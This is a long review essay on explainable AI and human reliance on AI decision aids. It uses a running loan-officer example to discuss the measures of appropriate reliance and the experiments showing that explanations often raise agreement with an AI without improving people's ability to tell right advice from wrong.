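# Explaining AI recommendations: reliance, unfamiliar reasoning and the knowledge users need

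## What explanations beside AI recommendations are for

An AI decision aid gives a person a recommendation on a case and leaves the decision to them. Doctors, recruiters and bank staff use such aids, many of which show reasons next to the recommendation. The field that produces these reasons is explainable AI (XAI). Its researchers usually hope that people who can see the reasons will accept good advice and reject bad advice.

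A loan officer at a bank opens an application on her screen and sees the applicant's income, the size of the loan and the credit history. Next to these figures, the screen shows an AI recommendation to decline, a confidence of 72%, and a short list of reasons: no credit history on file, loan large for the income, no co-applicant. She can skip the list, or read it and check any item against the documents. Then she approves or declines, and her name goes on the file. If the applicant complains, or the bank later finds that it has been turning good customers away, she and the bank have to answer for the decision, not the software.

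In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 online participants each judge eight loan requests after a practice round. One group worked without AI, one saw the model's prediction with its confidence and its general accuracy, and four groups saw all of that plus an explanation. The recommendation is the output itself, here "accept" or "reject". The explanation is whatever reasons, evidence or details of the model the screen adds, and the explanation interface is the part of the screen that shows them. A confidence figure is a borderline case. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, count it as useful information but not really as an explanation.

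### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is what users report believing about a system, usually on a questionnaire, while reliance is what they do with its advice. An officer may follow a model they distrust because forty applications are waiting, or praise the model and still overrule it often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust scale and their tendency to follow the AI's advice. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so favourable questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how users will act on advice. In the same experiment, participants who made more use of the explanations tended to report more trust, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less.

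Whether reliance is good depends on whether the advice was right. That gives four outcomes, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) shows in a diagram much like this table.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Calibrated reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Calibrated reliance |

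Overreliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Calibrated reliance only makes sense over a series of decisions. In Cau and Spano's main session, the model was right on five of the eight requests, so a participant who accepted everything would have accepted five right recommendations and overrelied on three wrong ones without judging any of them.

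The table is a simplification, and researchers disagree about how to improve it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the same definition and adds that researchers have never agreed on one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, calls the table's scheme the "traditional view" and objects that it ignores what users thought before they saw the advice. If an officer has already decided to decline and the AI then recommends declining, the scheme counts her as relying on the AI even though the recommendation didn't change her decision. Experimenters can address this by recording users' answers before showing them the advice.

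In the loan experiment, "right" meant agreement with the outcome recorded in a public dataset of 614 requests. A working bank learns whether approved borrowers repay, but never whether the people it declined would have repaid, so the loan officer can never fill in some cells of the table.

### What an explanation can contain

Cau and Spano's four explanation groups each saw a different kind of explanation for the same loan requests. *Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output. Participants saw a bar for every attribute of the applicant, green if it counted towards acceptance and purple if it counted towards rejection, with longer bars for stronger effects. The bars were calculated with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. *Example-based* explanations show similar past cases, in this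 study the three nearest applications in the training data. Each was shown with the model's prediction, so participants could see how the model treats similar applicants but not how the loans turned out.

A *rule* is an if-then statement that whenever the applicant meets certain conditions, the model nearly always gives a certain output. The experimenters required each rule to hold at least 95% of the time and also displayed the share of cases it covered. A *counterfactual* explanation shows what change in the input would have changed the output. Participants saw three altered versions of the application that would have flipped the prediction.

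Two further kinds of explanation are common outside that study. An aid may *cite evidence* that the user can open and inspect, such as a payslip or a passage in a document. Or it may give *free text*, a few sentences of prose supporting the recommendation. Free text can include any of the other kinds of explanation, but it may also contain nothing that anyone could check.

### How the output came about, and why it is right

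All of this content can serve two different accounts of the word "decline". One describes how the model got there, meaning which inputs moved the score and by how much. The other gives reasons why declining is correct, for example that the applicant's existing repayments take half of his income and the bank's policy sets the limit at 40%. Computer scientists often call only the first an explanation and call the second a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. The distinction goes back at least to Swartout's XPLAIN (1983), an early system that justified its recommendations from background knowledge, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019).

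Researchers use the word "justification" in different ways. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which takes a legal approach, treats an explanation as one part of a justification. Huang and Grote use the word for an institution's case for deploying a model.

The distinction matters because a system can give good reasons that it did not use. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) describes a model that answers questions about images and writes a sentence defending each answer. The model also marks the regions of the image behind the answer and the regions behind the sentence, and the two sets may differ. Similarly, the loan officer could see a true remark about high repayments beside a recommendation that the model actually based on the applicant's postcode. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output, so the remark about repayments is unfaithful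 even though it is true.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model. On this view, designers make a categorical mistake when they tune explanations to look intuitive, because the result may fit human expectations better than it fits the model. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues nearly the reverse for bank customers. People expect a judge to explain a decision through the facts of the case, the relevant provisions and a chain of argument, not through which neurons fired. Górski wants banks to give customers the same kind of explanation instead of weights and formulas.

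Each position seems right for its own reader. A developer looking for a postcode effect needs the faithful account, and a tidy justification would only get in the way. The officer has the payslips in front of her, so she can check a claim about repayments in seconds, but she can do little with a weight of 0.31. She also needs to know which kind of explanation she is reading. A justification can sound as convincing for a wrong answer as for a right one, and if she mistakes it for a record of how the model reached its answer, she will think she has inspected the model's reasoning when she has not.

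### Purposes that pull against each other

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a lending case in which three people need different content from an explanation. The loan officer wants to validate the recommendation and might look at similar past applicants. A rejected applicant wants to know what he could change. A bank executive cares little about either of these aims and wants to see that the model behaves sensibly across the whole portfolio.

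Researchers usually want explanations to help the officer catch errors. For that, an explanation has to look wrong when the advice is wrong, and she has to read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) assumed that participants would read the explanations. They then hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to pick the incorrect option, and 87% of those who saw that screen failed to follow it. This figure probably overstates how often people skip explanations. The AI agreed with the participants' own first answer in all of those cases, which gave them little reason to read further, and Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well.

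An explanation can also aim to get users to accept a recommendation, which is different from helping them judge it and sometimes conflicts with that. A bank that has paid for a model wants its staff to use it, and an officer who rejects sound advice costs the bank money too. A fluent paragraph supporting every recommendation may well persuade the officer, and so may an appeal to authority. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives the example of a notice that the best physicians in the country contributed to the system, which may win users over while telling them nothing about its limits. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that supportive text causes overreliance, because readers believe plausible prose without examining it closely. The same paper nevertheless proposes showing such text when a user's trust is low, in the hope of reducing underreliance. The same kind of text may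 therefore help sceptical users accept good advice and lead more trusting users to accept bad advice.

An aid may also be meant to teach. The officer could learn from explanations which signs of trouble to look for, and then judge better on her own. Withholding the recommendation altogether may help her learn. Cau and Spano describe a nutrition study by Gajos and Mamykina in which participants saw an explanation but no recommendation before deciding. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from this than people who do not. A manager with a backlog of applications, however, would see withholding recommendations only as a delay.

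Applicants can use explanations to contest decisions, and European law now gives them some support. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated credit assessments must receive an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit* (2025). The revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the directive entitles consumers to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, in the wording that Górski analyses.

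But a loan applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs different information from one who wants to succeed next time. Huang and Grote call the second aim recourse, and they show why one counterfactual cannot serve both. Advice on recourse has to name something the applicant can change, such as cancelling a credit card. Grounds for a challenge usually involve something the lender should not have used, such as race or age, which the applicant cannot change. "You would have received the loan with $5,000 more income" may be true and still leave out that a white applicant with the same file would have received it as well. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to show can choose one that does not reveal the discrimination.

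Showing more counterfactual explanations also makes it hard to rule out discrimination, because someone has to test every combination of attributes. In Huang and Grote's example, neither being white nor being a man would alone have changed the outcome, but being a white man would have. If each suspect attribute has just one alternative value, three attributes make seven combinations and ten make 1,023. Huang and Grote's argument also assumes that the machine decides alone. If an officer is also involved, the applicant would need to know how the officer interpreted the recommendation, which no explanation of the model can provide.

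An executive who must account for a model to supervisors and courts needs to understand the model as a whole. Researchers call an explanation of the whole model global and an explanation of a single output local. Górski points out that a global explanation can mislead an individual. For example, a model may give income half of the weight on average, even though credit history decided a particular applicant's case. The average is correct and an auditor needs it, but an applicant who reads it will try to raise their income instead of improving their credit history.

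Explanations can make users agree with an AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. If the advice is mostly right, users' results will improve anyway. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports what looks like an example. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down by type of data. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also no sign that explanations affected agreement differently for right and wrong advice.

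Explanations may require users to reason in ways for which they lack the training or habit. The loan officer reasons from policy limits and payslips, and she has to think differently to use a chart of signed contributions before she can object to anything. Górski describes research in which lawyers, who work with facts, evidence and chains of argument, received passages of text in which the fragments that had most influenced a classifier were marked. They were unsure how to interpret the markings.

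## How to measure whether an explanation improves reliance

Experimenters usually test whether advice changed a decision by asking participants for an answer before and after they see the advice. To isolate the effect of an explanation, they show some participants the advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one.

### The standard two-step experiment

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind, in which 200 online participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The experimenters knew the right answers because crowd workers had written the fakes for an earlier dataset.

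Participants first practised on two reviews and learned whether they had judged them correctly. They then judged 16 reviews without feedback. For each one, they read the plain text, decided whether it was genuine or fake, and rated their confidence. The screen then showed the AI's advice on whether the review was genuine or fake. A random half of the participants also saw a feature attribution, in which coloured highlights marked the words that had most influenced the model. Participants could then keep or change their answer, and they rated their confidence again. After the last review, they filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI.

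### Showing the advice straight away

In a one-step design, users see the advice together with the case and answer once. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this design because in many real decisions people don't give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. They also point out that people who have already given an answer may cling to it. But a one-step experiment can't record users changing their minds. Researchers can ask a separate group to work without AI, as Cau and Spano did with their loan requests, but that only shows how accurate people are on average, not what a particular user would have answered.

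Asking for an answer first may also alter the behaviour that researchers want to measure. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they can accept a recommendation. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced overreliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. About half saw the AI's prediction at once, and the rest answered first. About half of each group also saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best matched the prediction.

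The AI was wrong about four of the 15 students. Participants in the two-step groups, who answered before seeing the AI's advice, were more likely to accept this wrong advice, with odds about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step groups, whether or not they saw explanations. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to a second opinion, but did not test this. The AI was simulated and nothing depended on the answers, which limits how far the result generalizes. But low motivation doesn't easily explain the result, since careless participants in the two-step groups could simply have kept their first answer.

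Other comparisons have produced different results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-ray images, and those who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often. That experiment collected only eight submissions from this group and 11 from the group that saw the advice at the start. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a larger image-labelling experiment by Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in which answering first lowered both agreement with the AI and final accuracy.

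Whether participants answer before or after seeing the AI's advice can reverse the apparent effect of an explanation. In the student experiment, participants who answered first reported more trust with explanations than without (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), while those who saw the advice at once reported less (3.09 against 3.25). An evaluator should therefore test an explanation in the order the finished product will use. Spillner and colleagues recommend the two-step design, in which users answer first, for learning how users' judgement complements the AI's, and think that one step may suit the working product better. But of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps and only four included a one-step design.

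### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

In a two-step experiment, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues calculate two measures from the four combinations in which the first answer and the advice differ. They leave out the four in which the two agree. If a user keeps an answer that matches the advice, it is unclear whether she is relying on the AI or on herself, and if she changes it, she is relying on neither.

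*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the user switched to the advice, out of those where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share in which she kept her first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. "Switching share" and "resisting share" are easier names to remember.

Both shares run from 0 to 1. A user who accepts all advice has a switching share of 1 and a resisting share of 0, and a user who ignores all advice has the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 1 on both, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could notice.

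The measures have spread quickly. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the switching share and nine used the resisting share. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts its participants' decisions in the same way. Another ten of the reviewed studies used the traditional view, which ignores the first answer. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which keeps all eight combinations and classifies the AI's influence in each as beneficial or detrimental.

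If the officer wrongly declines an applicant and the AI agrees, she may well become surer of her mistake, but neither share will reflect that harm because both leave out cases of agreement. The shares can also rest on very few decisions. A participant who judged half of Schemmer's 16 reviews correctly, and was equally accurate on those where the AI was right and those where it was wrong, would have only four cases for each share. One changed answer would then move a share by 25 percentage points, so the measures are more informative about groups than about individuals.

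### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, the loan officer and the AI separately judge 100 applications whose right answers are known. Both are right on 50, only the AI is right on 30, only the officer is right on 15, and both are wrong on 5. The AI alone therefore scores 80 and the officer alone 65.

Assume that she never changes an answer that the AI shares. The 50 cases are then safe, the 5 are lost, and everything depends on the 45 disagreements:

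Score = 50 + (30 × switching share) + (15 × resisting share)

Without an explanation, both shares are 0.60. She gains 18 cases by switching and keeps 9 by resisting, for a score of 77. The table compares this with two invented explanations. One only makes her agree more often, and the other helps her discriminate, meaning she gets better at telling when the AI is right. The last column shows the scores if the 30 and the 15 are swapped, so that the officer alone would score 80 and the AI 65.

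| | Switching share | Resisting share | Score | Score with the 30 and 15 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 77 | 77 |
| Explanation that raises agreement | 0.80 | 0.40 | 80 | 74 |
| Explanation that helps her discriminate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 86 | 86 |

The explanation that raises agreement adds three points, which brings accuracy to 80, the same as the AI scores alone. An experimenter who looked only at the improvement in accuracy would report a success, although the bank could have had the same result without the officer or the explanation. When the officer is the better judge, the same explanation changes her behaviour in the same way but lowers accuracy by three points. The explanation that helps her tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones brings accuracy to 86 in both situations, which is higher than she or the AI achieves alone. Schemmer and colleagues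 call reliance appropriate only when the pair outperforms both of its members in this way.

Schoeffer and colleagues derive a general formula for the expected accuracy of users who cannot tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A user who accepts half of its advice at random can expect to be right 50% of the time. If an explanation persuades her to accept 90%, still at random, she can expect to be right 66% of the time. Her accuracy rises by 16 percentage points, although her judgement of the advice is still no better than chance.

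### Why trust, satisfaction and agreement mislead

Questionnaires are easy to run, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected some kind of self-report. But measuring only trust can miss an effect of explanations on behavior. In the hotel-review experiment, the switching share was 30% without explanations and 39% with them, while average trust was almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them.

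Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between reported trust and agreement with the AI, so trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Participants who thought they knew little about university studies reported less trust than others but followed the advice about as often. Some of them may have felt they had no better alternative.

Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would show only how much people rely on an AI, not whether they rely on it in the right cases. An honest explanation of a poor model ought to lower trust. Ratings of satisfaction or usefulness have the same weakness. The officer may like an explanation because it is short or confirms what she already thought. A bank choosing software has good reason to ask her opinion, but her answer is not evidence that she catches more errors.

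Agreement rates describe behaviour, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that they mix the user's independent judgement with the AI's influence. In the worked example, the officer and the AI agree on 55 applications before she sees any advice. Her final answers match the AI's on 79 applications without an explanation, 88 with the explanation that raises agreement, and 82 with the one that helps her tell correct advice from incorrect. Choosing the explanation with the highest agreement rate would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

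Counting only the times she accepts wrong advice ranks the two explanations correctly. The AI is wrong on 20 applications. She accepts its advice on 11 of them without an explanation, 14 with the explanation that raises agreement, and 8 with the other. But each total includes the 5 applications she would have got wrong by herself.

Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies from 729 search results. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so readers should expect a typical paper in the field to use weaker measures than the studies in their sample.

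### Comparing users with an ideal decision-maker

The switching and resisting shares count every mistake equally and don't show how well a user could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares users with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's own answer and the AI's advice, and always chooses the answer with the best expected result. The method produces four scores, which the loan example can illustrate if each right decision earns one point.

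The *baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. For the loan officer, it is 80. The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. It would be 95 if the applications contained enough information to show who was right in every disagreement, because the AI and the officer are both wrong in the other 5 cases. Combining their judgements could therefore add at most 15 points to the baseline. The officer's *actual* score without an explanation is 77, which is 18 points below the benchmark.

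The remaining score splits those 18 points by cause. Without an explanation, the officer follows the AI in 24 of the 45 disagreements, rightly in 18 and wrongly in 6. Guo and colleagues ask what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often but could choose the cases. She would pick 24 of the 30 cases in which the AI is right and score 89. The officer therefore loses 6 points by following the AI too seldom and the other 12 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*, and divide each by the possible gain, here 15 points, to compare experiments with different stakes.

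| | Follows the AI in disagreements | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 24 of 45 | 6 | 12 | 77 |
| Explanation that raises agreement | 33 of 45 | 3 | 12 | 80 |
| Explanation that helps her discriminate | 27 of 45 | 3 | 6 | 86 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 30 disagreements. The explanation that raises agreement brings the officer closer to that number but leaves her discrimination loss at 12 points, so she is no better at choosing when to follow it. (For Guo and colleagues, over-reliance means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would over a whole series, not accepting a single wrong recommendation.)

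The two losses need different remedies. An officer who follows a good model too seldom might only need to know its accuracy, while one who follows it in the wrong cases needs help recognising those cases. Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because the explanations made people follow the AI too readily. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed it too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped with that.

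Guo and colleagues also applied the method to an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), in which participants estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between participants who answered before seeing the advice and those who saw it from the start. The new analysis found that answering first reduced reliance loss and slightly increased discrimination loss. This suggests that answering first brings people closer to the right amount of reliance but doesn't help them choose the cases in which to rely on the advice.

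The benchmark is harder to calculate for a real experiment than for an invented one, because when every case is a different text, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit, which assumes that the ideal decision-maker can resolve every disagreement correctly and so overestimates how well that decision-maker would do. They check it against a lower limit, calculated by grouping similar cases. The method also assumes that the user chooses between two answers, so it doesn't yet cover cases such as a valuer settling on a house price between the AI's estimate and her own.

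### A checklist for judging a study

- How accurate were the AI and the participants separately? If the AI is much better, almost anything that raises agreement will raise accuracy. Guo and colleagues found this problem in an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), where even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from consulting the human answers.

- How much of the advice was wrong? Schemmer and colleagues used a model with 86% accuracy but selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. This produced plenty of errors to study. Someone using the same model at work would meet about one error in seven recommendations and might be less alert to it.

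- Did participants gain anything by being right? Schemmer's participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a base payment of €5.83. Spillner and colleagues paid £3 whatever the answers, so a participant who clicked through the cases lost nothing.

- Were the participants like the people who will use the aid, and was the AI real? In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies simulated the AI. Simulation matters particularly for explanations. Spillner's team chose the AI's errors at random, so no explanation could have revealed a systematic weakness.

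- How long did people use the aid? With only ten decisions, luck can look like skill. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a user who accepts seven recommendations at random, from an AI that is right on seven of the ten, has an 18% chance of beating it. Long sessions bring a different problem. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, gave 47 participants 50 short biographies and asked them to name each person's occupation. In three of the four groups, acceptance of wrong advice rose by about 1.5 percentage points with every five biographies, while participants spent less and less time on each one. The experiment could not establish whether they were getting tired or coming to trust the AI, and a loan officer who uses the same aid every day for a year could do both.

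## What experiments find about explanations and reliance

Explanations often change how much people agree with an AI or how confident they feel, but less often improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Researchers took some time to see this because early experiments looked encouraging.

### Early hopes and the 2020 result

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations, and many researchers cited this as a reason to build explanations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the improvements had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team. In that situation, as in the earlier worked example, agreeing with the AI more often is enough to raise accuracy.

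Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants. They tested it on three datasets, including the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, agreeing with the AI more often doesn't by itself improve the person's decisions. Suppose the loan officer and an AI disagree on 40 applications, and each is right on 20 of them. Explanations lead her to follow the AI on 28 instead of 20, but don't help her choose which. By following it on eight more, she can expect to gain four right answers and lose four.

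Participants in the experiment were more accurate with the AI's advice than either they or the AI were alone. Explanations did not increase this gain. They made participants more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

The paper appeared in final form in 2021, and its AI systems predate the language models that many people now use at work. But later experiments with newer systems found much the same thing.

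### Pooling the experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone statistically combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

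Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average loss as a Hedges' g of −0.23, or 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. The site wrongly describes the combination as worse than "either working alone". In the earlier worked example, the loan officer scored 65 alone, the AI scored 80, and the officer with the AI's advice scored 77. The meta-analysis would count that as a loss because 77 is below the AI's 80, although the advice improved her score by 12 points. The 3-point loss should matter to a bank that is free to automate the decision, but a bank that must keep an officer in charge should care more about the 12-point improvement.

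The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed much better results. Combinations also tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a clear difference. An earlier meta-analysis, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites, also found that adding explanations did not improve performance, although AI assistance itself did.

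### Feedback on outcomes

An average over so many experiments can hide conditions in which explanations help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspected that most of the experiments had given participants no chance to learn. They reviewed the papers behind the meta-analysis, which they count as 74 studies. In a typical study, participants completed about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without finding out which answers were right. Only ten studies included a condition with feedback on outcomes.

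An explanation may be more useful to someone who gets such feedback. If the loan officer learns how each case turned out, she may notice that the AI tends to be wrong when it cites a missing co-applicant. Without feedback, she can only judge whether the reason sounds plausible.

Berger and colleagues compared the studies on this point. A positive value in the table means the combination beat the better partner, and a negative value means it did worse. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true average lies within the range shown.

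| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average (Hedges' g) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. Explanations with feedback were associated with an average gain, but the evidence for it is much weaker, because the average comes from only 24 effect sizes and its range includes zero. Among conditions without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

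None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may therefore have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one other feature of the studies, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. Berger and colleagues still ask for experiments that vary feedback directly before anyone draws causal conclusions.

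Feedback may also be hard to provide at work. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from accurate, prompt feedback and poorly when it is noisy or late. A loan can take years to go bad, and by then the officer will hardly remember which reasons the screen showed. A bank could instead train her on old applications whose outcomes it knows.

### Confidence without accuracy

An experimenter can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice by showing them one after the other. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, with 27 participants who were paid according to how many visual puzzles they solved. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants had to work out which panel belonged there.

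Participants first answered alone. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a text written by a language model in one block of puzzles, and a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI in the other. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at each stage.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
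|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, with little change in confidence. The explanation then made participants slightly more confident but about as accurate as before. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, since no group took a third look without an explanation. Higher confidence without higher accuracy could matter at a bank if officers ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they feel unsure.

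Cohen and colleagues then gave 100 new participants ten difficult puzzles each. One group worked alone, and four groups saw AI answers, of which six were right and four wrong. Participants solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI. Showing a text, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option alongside the answer made no significant difference.

The researchers also counted how often participants replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one. Participants who read the text did so in 16.2% of cases, and those who saw the probabilities in 37.5%. However, each group had only 20 people, and the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups also received answers from different models, so the type of mistake, as well as the type of explanation, could have affected the results.

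### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Two experiments on car prices show how explanations can persuade people without helping them to judge. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants each decided whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers beforehand. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, and the experimenters chose the listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read a short text explaining the advice.

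The two gains from explanations described earlier average about 2.9 percentage points. They came from participants accepting right advice more often. Explanations raised that acceptance rate by 4.7 points, from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejections of wrong advice fell by 2.3 points.

Since three quarters of the advice was right, the increase counted three times as much as the decrease:

(0.75 × 4.7) − (0.25 × 2.3) = about 2.9 points

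If participants had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the gain would have been only 1.2 points. With an AI that was right a quarter of the time, they would have lost about half a point. Most of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the advice.

More agreement with the AI was still an improvement in this experiment, because participants trusted their own judgment too much. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice with a wrong answer. The most accurate of the four groups scored 66.9%, below the 75% expected from accepting every recommendation.

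The experimenters also showed some participants two further verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications. These participants accepted right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). They were more inclined to follow the AI when the two verdicts agreed, although the experimenters had arranged the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Both verdicts came from the same model, unlike the separate sources whose agreement people sensibly take as a good sign in everyday life.

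Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the psychological mechanism through which explanations might cause harm. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. About half also saw a feature attribution. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of the advice was wrong. Participants received no feedback on their performance.

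After the last car, a questionnaire asked participants how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent they thought the AI was, and how responsible they considered it for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to relate these answers to harmful switches, in which a participant gave up a right answer for wrong advice.

They found that, on balance, people who felt they understood the AI better made more harmful switches (+0.173, the sum of three coefficients). These people tended to think the AI more competent, which went with more harmful switches (+0.211), and to give it more of the responsibility, which also went with more harmful switches (+0.217). But among people who saw the AI as equally competent and equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better made fewer harmful switches (−0.255).

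The experiment supports this account only weakly, though the account is plausible and the point about responsibility should worry a bank that relies on its officers to catch mistakes. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they could not assign feelings of understanding, trust or responsibility, and people who differ in these may differ in many other ways. Trust and perceived understanding were also so closely correlated (0.77) that their effects are hard to separate. The most direct test compares how many harmful switches people made with and without explanations. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

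### Explanations that point to evidence

The results are more encouraging when an explanation points users to something they can examine themselves. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams at two tournaments, helped by AI systems that other people had built for the event. On the relevant questions, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and settled on a final answer.

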